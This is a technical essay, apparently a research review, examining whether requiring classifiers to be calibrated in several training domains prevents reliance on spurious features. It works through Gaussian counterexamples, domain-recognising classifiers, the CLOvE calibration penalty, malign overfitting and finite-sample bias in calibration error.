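The CALIBER results are evidence against any general rule that better calibration brings better OOD accuracy. They are less direct evidence about multi-domain calibration, because all the training problems came from mathematics and the rewards did not require calibration in several domains. The model also writes its probability separately from its answer, so it can correct the probability without changing the answer, much as post-hoc recalibration does.

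### Room for a direct effect

Finding a common cause would not rule out a direct effect. Let $T$ be a third factor such as pretraining, $C$ a score for calibration and $R$ a score for OOD accuracy, and suppose that across a set of models

$$C=aT+u,\qquad R=bT+cC+v,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are independent noise. Here $c$ is the direct effect of calibration. If one ignores $T$ and fits a line that predicts $R$ from $C$, its slope is

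$$c+ab\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(C)}.$$

When $T$ improves both scores, the second term is positive, so the correlation overstates the direct effect or appears even when there is none. When $T$ improves calibration but harms OOD accuracy, as weight decay may do on PACS, the second term is negative and can hide a real effect.

Adjusting for in-distribution accuracy doesn't solve this problem, because the calibration requirement may affect that accuracy. In the Two-Bit problem, a requirement that makes a network stop using colour lowers its accuracy in the training domains and raises it at test. Comparing only networks with equal in-distribution accuracy would exclude the change being studied.

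The linear-Gaussian theorems of Wald and colleagues also hold whatever the third factor is. Pretraining, model size and learning rate could all influence how a classifier reaches its weights, but exact calibration in enough varied domains would still force the spurious weights to zero. The common-cause view is therefore more convincing as an explanation of correlations among networks trained without a calibration requirement than as an argument about what such a requirement would do.

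## When a model can be calibrated in every training domain and still rely on spurious features

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated in every training domain and still depend on a spurious feature. The linear-Gaussian theorem of Wald and colleagues rules this out if the model is linear and there are enough varied domains. Each of the three examples below relaxes part of these assumptions. The numbers in the examples and their variations are original calculations, not published results.

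### Too few domains

Suppose the label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a classifier sees two Gaussian features that are independent given the label. When the label is $+1$, the stable feature $x_1$ has mean 1 and variance 1 in every domain, while the spurious feature $x_2$ has mean 1 and variance 1 in domain A but mean 2 and variance 2 in domain B. When the label is $-1$, each mean has the opposite sign.

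Let $s=x_1+x_2$. Given a positive label, $s$ has mean 2 and variance 2 in A, and mean 3 and variance 3 in B. When two classes have means $\pm m$ and the same variance $v$, the log-odds of a positive label are $2ms/v$, which equals $2s$ in both domains. The classifier

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2s}}$$

is therefore exactly calibrated in A and B, although half of its score comes from the spurious feature. The table compares its accuracy with that of classifiers that use only one feature.

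| Domain | Spurious mean, variance | Both features | Spurious only | Stable only | True log-odds given $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 1, 1 | 92% | 84% | 84% | $2s$ |
| B (training) | 2, 2 | 96% | 92% | 84% | $2s$ |
| C (possible third domain) | 0.5, 1 | 86% | 69% | 84% | $1.5s$ |
| Test | −2, 2 | 28% | 8% | 84% | $-0.67s$ |

Requiring accuracy as well as calibration makes reliance on the spurious feature more likely here. The classifier that uses both features is the best possible predictor in domains A and B, because the log-odds given the two features are $2x_1+2x_2$ in both. The classifier that uses only the spurious feature is also calibrated in both domains, and it is at least as accurate as the stable classifier.

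The example doesn't depend on the round numbers. If the variance in B were 2.1, a classifier that weighted the stable feature 1.18 times as heavily as the spurious one would be calibrated in both domains.

Exact IRM has the same weakness. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study similar Gaussian data with no more training domains than spurious features. They prove that if the spurious means are linearly independent, some linear predictor satisfies the IRM constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower training loss than the best predictor on the stable features. Another predictor satisfies the constraint using only spurious features and beats the stable predictor in every domain where those features are informative enough.

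The classifier is miscalibrated in domain C, where it outputs 0.88 for an input with $s=1$ but the true probability is 0.82. The average gap in C is only about 0.03, and the classifier is still more accurate there than one that uses only the stable feature. Someone who checked only accuracy in C would therefore prefer the wrong classifier, but a precise enough calibration test would reveal the problem.

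With A, B and C as training domains, no linear classifier that uses the spurious feature is calibrated in all three. A and C alone are enough to ensure this. The spurious feature has the same variance in both but different means, so any weight on it makes the ratio of mean to variance differ between them. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) describes earlier theory in which a few training domains are enough if the shifts among them are large. In this example the kind of shift matters more than its size, because B is further from A than C is, yet calibration in A and B does not rule out using the spurious feature.

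### Why the theorem needs a linear model

Calibration in both A and C rules out reliance on spurious features only for linear classifiers. Consider a classifier that ignores the stable feature and outputs 0.58 when $x_2$ lies between 0 and about 1.61 or below about −1.61, and 0.42 otherwise. It is calibrated in both A and C, where 58% of the cases given 0.58 are positive. The stronger correlation in A makes the classifier more accurate near zero, but this is offset because more positive cases fall above the upper cut-off, where it gets them wrong. In a domain where the spurious mean is 3, this classifier would be right only 8% of the time.

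At 58%, its training accuracy is too low for anyone to choose it over the stable feature. But whether $x_2$ falls in those bands is equally informative in A and C, so a classifier can use this information alongside the stable feature and stay calibrated in both. This raises training accuracy from 84.1% to 84.4%. The most accurate calibrated classifier for these two domains therefore uses the spurious feature, although this particular rule does little harm, since its accuracy is still 81% with a spurious mean of 3.

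A nonlinear classifier can have as many cut-offs as it needs, so it can probably satisfy the calibration equations for more domains. Arjovsky and colleagues had this difficulty with IRM, and could not formulate a nonlinear version of "general position" and prove that it holds for almost all sets of domains. But two domains were often enough in their experiments, and they suggested that in those problems only the causal features could give the same conditional averages in both.

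### A shortcut that does not vary

Calibration can't detect a spurious feature whose relation to the label is the same in all training domains. If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain, a classifier that follows colour with 90% confidence is calibrated in all of them, but it will be wrong 90% of the time once agreement falls to 10%. More data of the same kind would not help, because nothing in it would distinguish colour from a genuine feature that predicts the label better than shape does.

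*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) gives an example in which the stable feature fully determines the label and the classifier still fails. The inputs are $x_1=x_c+\alpha_d$ and $x_2=\alpha_d$, where $\alpha_d$ is a constant for each domain, and the label is positive exactly when $x_c\ge0$. In the training domains $\alpha_d$ is 1 and 2, but the distribution of $x_c$ shifts in the opposite direction, so in both domains $x_1$ lies between 2 and 4 for every positive case and between −1 and 1 for every negative case. A classifier that puts the boundary at $x_1=1.5$ makes no errors in training. At test $\alpha_d$ is 0, and the classifier's accuracy is 62.5%, with only a quarter of the positive cases correct. A classifier that predicted positive when $x_1-x_2\ge0$ would have classified every case correctly.

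Mahajan and colleagues use this example against a different condition, that the representation be independent of the domain given the label. The example applies equally to calibration, because a classifier that outputs 1 for every positive case and 0 for every negative one is calibrated in every training domain.

Nearly equal rates of agreement between colour and label across domains cause almost the same problem as exactly equal rates, which are a special case. The next table shows a classifier that follows colour and outputs the average of the rates in the two training domains.

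| Colour agrees in training | Output for the favoured colour | Calibration gap in each domain | Accuracy when colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 0.85 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 90% and 85% | 0.875 | 0.025 | 10% |
| 90% and 89% | 0.895 | 0.005 | 10% |
| 90% and 90% | 0.90 | 0 | 10% |

Exact calibration rules out the first three classifiers, but a developer who tolerates a gap of 0.01 would accept the third, whose test accuracy is as low as the first's.

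To identify the invariant features, *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) assumes, among other conditions, that adding a spurious feature produces associations that differ between domains. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, prove that their method for finding invariant features converges faster when the domains are more varied. Both results are consistent with the table, where the evidence against colour shrinks gradually as the domains become more alike.

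### A domain the model can recognise

The third failure occurs even when colour's reliability varies widely. In the original Two-Bit problem, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first training domain and 80% in the second. Suppose the input also includes a mark $D$ that is $+1$ in the first domain and $-1$ in the second. A classifier could then follow colour, outputting 0.9 or 0.1 when $D = +1$ and 0.8 or 0.2 when $D = -1$.

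This classifier is exactly calibrated in both domains. It also counts as invariant under Wald and colleagues' definition, which compares domains only at outputs they share. The output 0.9 never occurs in the second domain, so the definition does not compare the domains at that output. At test, where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, the classifier is right 10% of the time whichever mark the image carries.

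Training would also favour this classifier, because with labels 0 and 1 its mean squared error over the two training domains is 0.125, compared with 0.1875 for the classifier that uses only shape. The mark therefore allows a classifier with lower error than the shape-only one to pass the calibration test, much as a mark that identified the hospital allowed a classifier to stay calibrated when the share of ill patients changed.

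A linear model can't follow this rule. Write $c=\pm1$ for the colour. The log-odds that the rule requires are

$$1.79\,c+0.41\,c\,D ,$$

and the second term is a product of two inputs. A linear score can only add a multiple of $D$, which shifts the score by the same amount for both colours. If the mark raised the output for one colour from 0.8 to 0.9, it would also raise the output for the other colour from 0.2 to 0.36, when the rule needs 0.1. The Gaussian theorem excludes the mark in a second way as well: with balanced labels, its data model gives each feature the same average in every domain.

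A small neural network can compute the product $cD$. For inputs of $\pm1$, $cD=|c+D|-1$, and two ReLU hidden units are enough to compute the absolute value. In Wald and colleagues' experiments, the part of the model trained with the calibration penalty was a network with three hidden layers.

The switching classifier can be nearly calibrated in every domain even if the mark is imperfect. If the mark identifies the domain correctly 99% of the time, the classifier's output is off by 0.1 on 1% of the images, so its average calibration gap is only 0.001 in each domain. Requiring exact calibration would still rule the classifier out, because the theorem of Kamath and colleagues for finite inputs applies again when the mark makes errors.

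The multicalibration theory of Wu and colleagues guarantees calibration only in test domains that are linear combinations of the training domains, which explains why all three examples fail. The original Two-Bit test domain is such a combination, but it stops being one when the mark is added. Test images with the first mark can then only come from the first training domain, and rescaling a domain with 90% agreement cannot produce 10% agreement. A test domain where colour reverses is also not a combination of the training domains if colour agrees 90% of the time in all of them, and the Gaussian test domain is not a combination of A and B.

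### Domains that are recognisable without a mark

A separate mark isn't necessary when the input has many dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that recognises training domains from the spurious features themselves. They place a ball around each training domain's average spurious features, large enough to contain nearly all of that domain's inputs. The predictor uses only stable features for inputs inside the balls and, as ERM would, all features for inputs outside them.

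In the training domains this predictor is almost indistinguishable from the best invariant one. With unit variances, the share of training inputs outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\min\{\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2\}}{8}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of spurious features and $\epsilon>1$ sets the size of the balls. With 1,000 spurious features and $\epsilon=1.5$, that is about $3\times10^{-14}$. Since the best invariant predictor is calibrated in every domain of this kind, the calibration error of its imitation must be of the same tiny order. But nearly all inputs from a sufficiently different domain fall outside the balls. If the spurious correlations there are strongly reversed, accuracy can fall below about 2.5%.

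Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM and its alternatives don't fundamentally improve on ERM for nonlinear data. This conclusion seems too strong for calibration. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but training hardly favours it, because using spurious features on so few inputs barely lowers the loss. The classifier that reads a mark is a more realistic danger because it lowers the training loss substantially.

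### Evidence that networks recognise hospitals

A network can easily recognise which hospital an image came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. They trained a network to identify the source, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. With this accuracy, the switching classifier above would have an average calibration gap below 0.0001.

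They also found that networks trained to detect pneumonia use this information. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two systems combined, but only 0.733 on NIH images alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone. Networks trained on one system had AUCs close to these last two. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from telling the two systems apart, which helps because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were positive and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking patients only by hospital system gave an AUC of 0.861. The network trained on both systems had an AUC of 0.815 on images from Indiana.

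To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems. When the two systems had equal pneumonia rates, the model performed as well at Indiana as on new images from the training systems. A roughly tenfold difference in rates improved performance on the training systems but not at Indiana.

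More recent models also encode the source of an image. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten large models that convert images of tissue into numerical features. Logistic regression on those features identified which of five medical centres had supplied an image, with 99.3% accuracy for one model, Phikon-v2, and 69.2% for the model with the lowest accuracy. Centre identity also contributed to mistakes. When a simple classifier based on Phikon-v2 chose the wrong cancer type, the most similar image of that wrong type came from the same centre as the test image more than 95% of the time, against 20% by chance. Wald and colleagues report some of their gains on Camelyon17, which consists of the same kind of image.

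*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) attributes the poor accuracy of COVID-19 detectors on unseen sources to cues of this kind, such as differences in X-ray machines or patient positioning.

These studies show that networks can recognise a domain and that doing so affects their predictions, but not that a network gives a spurious feature a different weight in each hospital. Adjusting for a hospital's pneumonia rate only requires adding a constant to the log-odds, which a linear model with access to the mark could also do. The switching classifier is therefore a plausible failure for deep networks, but there is no direct evidence of it so far.

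### Would more domains help?

Defenders of the causal view can reply that these examples use only two training domains. If a shortcut happens to hold in both, adding domains helps as long as the shortcut fails in some of the new ones. For example, if a mark has a reversed meaning in 5% of hospitals, there is a 36% chance that 20 randomly chosen hospitals include none of these. With 60 hospitals, the chance is under 5%.

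In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) prove a general version. They assume that training and test domains are drawn at random from the same family, and that some classifier in the chosen class has an acceptable error in all of them. The learner picks a classifier whose worst error across the training domains is low. The number of training domains it needs depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of domains for which the class contains a classifier for every pattern of clear success and failure. It is at most proportional to $d\log(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the margin between success and failure and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every way.

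The result also explains why domain recognition is less of a threat when there are many domains. A classifier with a separate rule for each of 500 hospitals needs far more flexibility than one with two rules, and a limited class may not contain it. For deep networks the guarantee is weak, because a network with millions of parameters can have a VC dimension in the millions, and the bound could then require more hospitals than exist. The number actually needed may be much lower, since the shattering dimension is 1 if all the domains are sufficiently alike. But the learner in this theorem minimises its worst error and is not required to be calibrated, so the result is better evidence for collecting more domains than for calibration.

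Stronger assumptions about the data can reduce the number of training domains needed. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) gives an algorithm that, under a restricted data model, needs a number of domains that grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. Like the theorems of Wald and colleagues, this result assumes unlimited data from each domain.

### Restricting what the model can use

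Another reply is to restrict the model so that it can't construct elaborate rules. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) does this without requiring the model to be linear. The predictor is a neural network that selects some of the input variables and can combine them in any way. For each domain, a second network receives the same selected variables and is trained to predict the first network's errors. The first network is penalised heavily when the second predicts them well.

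This amounts to a stricter condition than calibration. If the predictor $g$ uses the variables $X_S$, a zero penalty requires

$$g(X)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S,\,E=e]$$

in every training domain $e$. The output must be right for every combination of the selected variables, not just on average among the inputs that share it. This rules out the classifier with bands, whose output of 0.58 is too low for some values of $x_2$ and too high for others.

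Gu and colleagues prove that two domains can be enough to recover the invariant variables, under a condition they describe as minimal. Whenever adding some variables would bias the prediction, the relation between those variables and the label must differ between two domains, at values that occur in both. A perfect domain mark violates this condition because no combination of colour and mark occurs in both training domains. There are then no shared values at which the relation could differ, so the switching classifier has a penalty of zero.

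The method also needs a heavier penalty as the domains become more alike. The required weight is proportional to the bias that a spurious variable causes divided by the variation in that bias between domains. In the Two-Bit problem, this ratio is about 31 when colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in the other, and about 4,200 when the figures are 90% and 89%.

The larger obstacle for images is that the method selects among observed variables. Gu and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier of cows and camels that receives body shape and background colour as separate inputs. In a photograph, the same pixels carry both, so selecting pixels doesn't separate them.

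### Adding another invariance penalty

Developers could also combine calibration with a penalty on differences between domains. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) gives some support for this. It treats optimality in every training domain as necessary for generalisation, but sufficient only with a further condition, such as an invariant representation. In the example with the mark, requiring the outputs to have the same distribution in both domains would reject the switching classifier, because it outputs 0.9 only in the first domain and 0.8 only in the second.

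Some added checks would miss the switching classifier. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) requires the mean squared error within a domain to be the same at every value of the prediction, although its level may differ between domains. The switching classifier would pass, because its error is 0.09 at both outputs in the first domain and 0.16 at both in the second. However, the check is meant for regression, and the paper relies on differences between domains to identify the right predictor.

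A classifier can still rely on colour when the penalty also requires its outputs to match across domains. It can recognise the first domain and reverse its colour-based answer on an eighth of the images there, chosen by an irrelevant detail such as the brightness of one pixel. That answer is then right 80% of the time in both domains, so the classifier can output 0.8 or 0.2 in each and be calibrated. Its outputs also have the same distribution in both domains, overall and given the label, and its squared error of 0.16 is still lower than the shape classifier's 0.1875. If the network applies the reversal before its feature layer, penalties that compare features and labels across the training domains cannot detect it either. It is unknown whether training would find such a contrived rule, but the penalties alone do not exclude it.

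Information about which inputs share causal features can close this gap. Mahajan and colleagues prove that, in their causal model, data from several domains do not identify the causal features without further assumptions. They therefore propose penalising differences between the representations of inputs that share causal features but come from different domains, such as two photographs of one object from different angles. They tested this on synthetic data with a simple spurious feature and a more complex stable one. In the unseen domain, ERM reached 57.6% accuracy, the best of six distribution-matching methods reached 64.7%, and their penalty reached 77.8% with correctly matched pairs. Such a penalty directly measures whether the model responds to spurious features, while calibration does so only indirectly, but the penalty requires knowing which inputs should be treated alike.

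## Whether training on finite data can produce calibration across domains

The theorems about calibration assume that a classifier is calibrated on each hospital's whole distribution of patients. A developer has only a finite sample from each hospital and has to train on a measure of miscalibration computed from that sample. This measure may not match the definition in the theorems. A network may also score well on the training examples but remain miscalibrated on new patients from the same hospitals.

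### The CLOvE penalty, term by term

Wald and colleagues train networks with CLOvE (Calibration Loss Over Environments), which measures miscalibration in each training domain and sums the results. The measure comes from *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings* (Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain, 2018). The ECE is a poor training target because it jumps whenever an example moves from one bin to the next, so Kumar and colleagues compare examples in pairs.

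For example $i$, let $r_i$ be the classifier's confidence, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the predicted class is correct and 0 if not. For the $m_e$ examples from domain $e$, the measure is

$$M_e(f)=\frac{1}{m_e^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-r_i)(c_j-r_j)\,k(r_i,r_j),\qquad k(r,r')=e^{-2.5\,(r-r')^2}.$$

(Wald and colleagues' printed definition of $c_i$ would count every positive label as correct. This appears to be a slip, and the formula here follows Kumar and colleagues.)

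A correct prediction at confidence 0.8 has $c_i-r_i=0.2$, and a wrong one has $-0.8$. If 80% of predictions at this confidence are correct, the differences average zero. If only 70% are, they average $-0.1$. The kernel $k$ equals 1 for two examples with the same confidence and falls as their confidences move apart, so pairs with similar confidence count most. With unlimited data, $M_e$ is zero exactly when the share of correct predictions matches the confidence at every level.

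Training with CLOvE solves

$$\min_f\ \sum_e R^e(f)+\lambda\sum_e M_e(f).$$

The ordinary loss $R^e$ favours accurate classifiers over constant ones. Because the penalty has a separate term for each domain, overconfidence in one hospital can't offset underconfidence in another. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the sum of the losses and the sum of the penalty terms.

Within a domain, errors at different confidences can still largely cancel, because this kernel is wide. With two classes, confidence lies between 0.5 and 1, and over that range $k$ never falls below 0.53. Suppose a classifier is overconfident by 0.1 on half the examples, at confidence 0.9, and underconfident by 0.1 on the other half, at 0.7. The penalty is about 0.0005. If it were overconfident by 0.1 on both halves, the penalty would be about 0.0095, although the ECE is 0.1 in both cases. Kumar and colleagues used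 a more sharply peaked kernel, for which the second penalty is four times the first instead of twenty. They prove that for kernels like these $\sqrt{M_e}$ is never larger than the ECE. There is no matching bound in the other direction, so the ECE can be much larger even when the penalty is small.

The sum also pairs each example with itself, which makes the penalty positive even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. In a batch of 64 examples at confidence 0.75, these self-pairs add about 0.003 to the penalty, as much as a calibration error of 0.05 would. The self-pairs probably do little harm, because with two classes $(c_i-r_i)^2$ is the squared error of the output.

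### Errors in opposite classes can cancel

Lemma 1, which links calibration to invariance, concerns the output $f(X)$, whereas CLOvE uses confidence. The difference between correctness and confidence, $c-r$, equals $Y-f(X)$ when the output is above one half and $f(X)-Y$ when it is below.

Suppose 90% of patients with output 0.8 and 30% of those with output 0.2 are ill. Both outputs are too low by 0.1. But the classifier's confidence is 0.8 for all these patients, and its predictions are correct for 90% of the first group and 70% of the second. If the groups are the same size, it is right 80% of the time, so the penalty is zero.

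Wald and colleagues state as a corollary that CLOvE is zero if and only if the classifier is perfectly calibrated in every training domain. The corollary holds for calibrated confidence, but not for calibration as Lemma 1 defines it, so a classifier that relies on a spurious feature can still have a CLOvE of zero. In the following example, half the patients in each hospital are ill, and a classifier outputs 0.8 for patients whose X-ray carries a technician's mark and 0.2 for the rest.

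| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients with a mark | 80% | 90% |
| Healthy patients with a mark | 20% | 30% |
| Share ill among marked patients (output 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Share ill among unmarked patients (output 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Correct decisions (confidence 0.8) | 80% | 80% |

The CLOvE penalty is zero in both hospitals, although the mark means something different in each. Requiring the output to be calibrated would rule out this classifier, because both its outputs are too high in the second hospital.

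The gap probably matters little on Colored MNIST, because the two classes mirror each other and a network that treats red and green alike makes the same errors in both. The gap also happens to help when the share of ill patients varies between hospitals, because CLOvE, like the ECE binned by confidence, then does not penalise the classifier that uses only shape.

Replacing $c-r$ with $Y-f$ and computing the kernel from the outputs fixes this problem. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) writes the measure in this form, which gives a penalty of about 0.007 instead of zero for the patients with outputs 0.8 and 0.2. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) derives Kumar and colleagues' measure as a special case of a more general one by considering only the most probable class.

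### Calibration on examples the network has memorised

Kumar and colleagues prove that $\sqrt{M_e}$ computed from $m$ examples differs from its true value by an amount of order $1/\sqrt m$. With 10,000 examples from a hospital, the difference is below about 0.065 with 95% probability. But this holds only if the classifier was chosen without using those examples, so it doesn't apply to the examples used for training.

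The problem is worst when a network interpolates, which means that it classifies every training example correctly. Every $c_i$ is then 1, and the penalty becomes

$$M_e(f)=\frac{1}{m_e^2}\sum_{i,j}(1-r_i)(1-r_j)\,k(r_i,r_j).$$

Once the network classifies every training example correctly, all the terms in the calibration penalty are positive or zero, and they vanish as confidence approaches 1. If confidence is 0.99 throughout, the penalty is 0.0001 in every hospital, whichever features the network uses. On new patients from those hospitals, the network might be right 85% of the time in one and 95% in another. Kumar and colleagues note that at 100% training accuracy their penalty agrees with the ordinary loss and cannot prevent overfitting.

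Experiments also show that calibration on training data does not guarantee calibration on new data. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) trained image classifiers with several optimisers and losses. All reached almost perfect accuracy and almost zero ECE on the training images, but their calibration on test images differed. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) split calibration error on new data into calibration error on the training set and the gap between training and test calibration error. It found that deep networks are typically calibrated on their training set, and that the calibration gap is no larger than the gap between training and test classification error. For a network with 100% training accuracy and 75% test accuracy, that still allows a calibration error of up to 0.25.

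*What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves that calibration on training examples carries over to new ones if the training method produces models that behave nearly the same, in a strong statistical sense, on both. An interpolating network with imperfect test accuracy fails this requirement because it gets every training example right but some test examples wrong.

The developer therefore needs held-out data from every training domain. Wald and colleagues had this for the Camelyon17 tissue images. They trained a network on images from four hospitals, then used CLOvE to train a smaller network on its internal features, with 15,000 separate image patches per hospital. Using separate patches guards against memorisation by the first network. But the smaller network has three hidden layers and might overfit its own 60,000 patches, and its calibration would then need checking on another held-out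 set. The patches also come from only ten slides per hospital. Patches from one slide share a patient and a stain, so 15,000 of them provide much less information about a hospital than 15,000 patients would.

Some evidence suggests that training with the penalty can work on finite data. Wald and colleagues trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour, rather than the digit, is the stable feature. Colour disagrees with the label 5% of the time in every environment, while the digit disagrees 10% and 20% of the time in the training environments and 90% at test. Most of the CLOvE networks came close to the test loss of the best invariant classifier. The IRMv1 networks' results varied more, and those with the lowest training objective had a higher test loss. CLOvE had more difficulty when the digit was the stable feature. The networks misread digits about as often as the digit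 disagreed with the label, which was 5% of the time, and this made the exact invariant classifier hard to find.

### Malign overfitting

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that a learning algorithm required to fit every training example may be unable to find an invariant classifier, even if one exists that fits them all.

Their data have labels $y=\pm1$ with equal probability, and $d$ input features

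$$x=y\,(\mu_c+\theta_e\,\mu_s)+\text{noise},$$

where the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The vector $\mu_c$ is the stable signal. The spurious signal $\mu_s$ is perpendicular to it, and its strength $\theta_e$, between $-1$ and 1, depends on the domain. There are two training domains, the first with $\theta_1=1$. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$, and its error rate in a domain with strength $\theta$ is

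$$Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu_c+\theta\,(w\cdot\mu_s)}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. The robust error is the highest error rate over all $\theta$. If $w\cdot\mu_s$ is at least as large as $w\cdot\mu_c$, some $\theta$ makes the numerator zero, and the classifier does no better than a coin toss there.

A classifier separates the data with margin $\gamma$ if every training example is on the correct side of the boundary, at a distance of more than $\gamma\sigma\sqrt d$. Theorem 1 takes any sample sizes above 65 per domain, with $N$ examples in total, and any margin up to $1/(4\sqrt N)$. It states that there are problems of this kind, with more features than examples, for which three things hold, each with probability at least 99%:

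- **Invariance is attainable.** A two-stage algorithm learns a classifier whose robust error is below any target chosen in advance.
- **Interpolation is attainable.** The average of $y_i x_i$ over the training examples separates the data with a margin above $1/(4\sqrt N)$.
- **Interpolation precludes invariance.** If the directions of $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are random, any classifier learned from the data that separates them with margin $\gamma$ has a robust error of at least 50%.

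For a low enough target error, the ideal weights $w=\mu_c$ also separate the training data. But many other weights do too, and one can't tell from the data which are invariant.

The proof first shows that only combinations of the training examples matter. In a space with far more dimensions than examples, any part of $w$ outside their span is a guess about two random directions, and is almost certainly close to perpendicular to both. So one can write $w=\sum_i\beta_i y_i x_i$, which gives approximately

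$$w\cdot\mu_c\approx\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2\sum_i\beta_i,\qquad w\cdot\mu_s\approx\lVert\mu_s\rVert^2\Bigl(\sum_{i\in 1}\beta_i+\theta_2\sum_{i\in 2}\beta_i\Bigr).$$

Suppose $\theta_2=0$. For $w$ to ignore the spurious signal, the weights $\beta_i$ of the first domain's examples must sum to about zero. But noise makes the examples nearly perpendicular to one another, so which side of the boundary an example falls on depends mainly on its own weight. Fitting all the first domain's examples with a margin therefore forces the sum of their weights well above zero, and $w$ picks up the spurious signal.

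For the theorem to apply, the spurious signal generally has to be stronger than the stable one, and $\theta_2$ can't be far below zero unless the second domain is very small. With 800 and 100 examples and the largest margin the theorem allows, $\theta_2$ has to be above about $-0.04$. If the spurious correlation were clearly reversed in the second domain, that domain's examples could help cancel the spurious signal.

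### The two-stage algorithm and its tests

The algorithm that succeeds splits each domain's data in half. From the first halves it computes one classifier per domain, $w_1$ and $w_2$, by averaging $y_i x_i$. It then uses the second halves to look for the best combination $v_1w_1+v_2w_2$, requiring that positive examples get the same average score in both domains. If $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0.5$, the two classifiers are approximately $\mu_c+\mu_s$ and $\mu_c+0.5\mu_s$. Subtracting half of the first from the second removes the spurious signal and leaves $0.5\mu_c$. The requirement works because the second stage fits only two numbers, so it can't memorise the held-out examples.

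Wald, Yona and colleagues simulated the model with 800 examples from one domain, 100 from the other, $\theta_1=1$, $\theta_2=0$ and a spurious signal twice as long as the stable one. They compared ERM with five methods for learning invariance or robustness, including IRMv1. With few features, the five methods had much higher robust accuracy than ERM. Beyond about 100 features, they interpolated and lost their advantage, and IRMv1 became almost identical to ERM. The two-stage algorithm did not interpolate and learned robust classifiers as the number of features grew. The comparison did not include CLOvE, but the theorem applies to it whenever it separates the training data with a margin.

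The second test used Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Wald, Yona and colleagues passed 4,795 training images through a fixed network, expanded the result into between 50 and 2,500 random features, and trained logistic regression on them. They penalised differences between the two backgrounds in the false negative rate, the share of waterbirds classified as landbirds. In ordinary training, the penalty reduced the difference only with fewer than about 1,000 features, the point at which the classifier began to interpolate. In the two-stage algorithm, it reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. Both stages used the same training images, so the benefit came from the small second stage and not from held-out data.

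These results suggest that overfitting can make an invariance penalty ineffective, but not that overfitting is the only factor affecting robustness. With few features, neither ERM nor the penalised methods interpolated the training data, yet the penalised methods were still more robust.

The model also gives no evidence that calibration works better than other invariance criteria. As in the earlier Gaussian examples, a classifier can be calibrated in both domains only if the log-odds rise with its score at the same rate in both. The noise has the same variance in both domains, so this requires $w\cdot\mu_s=0$. Wald, Yona and colleagues show that requiring the domains to have the same distribution of scores given the label, or the same distribution of losses, leads to the same equation. Each of these criteria would remove the spurious signal if a learner could satisfy it on the true distributions,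 and each would fail if the classifier interpolated the training data.

### Estimating calibration in each domain

Measuring calibration on held-out data avoids the bias of reusing training examples, but the measurement is still noisy. In a bin with few examples, the share of correct predictions differs from the confidence by chance, and every such difference adds to the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated classifier's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and grouped by value into ten bins, its measured ECE averages about 0.10 with 100 examples, 0.03 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that this upward bias is at most of order $\sqrt{B/n}$ for $B$ bins and $n$ examples.

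A classifier that is perfectly calibrated at every hospital will appear ten times worse calibrated at a hospital with 100 held-out patients than at one with 10,000. A developer can avoid this by using the same number of patients from each hospital, or by simulating labels from the classifier's outputs to estimate the ECE that chance alone would produce.

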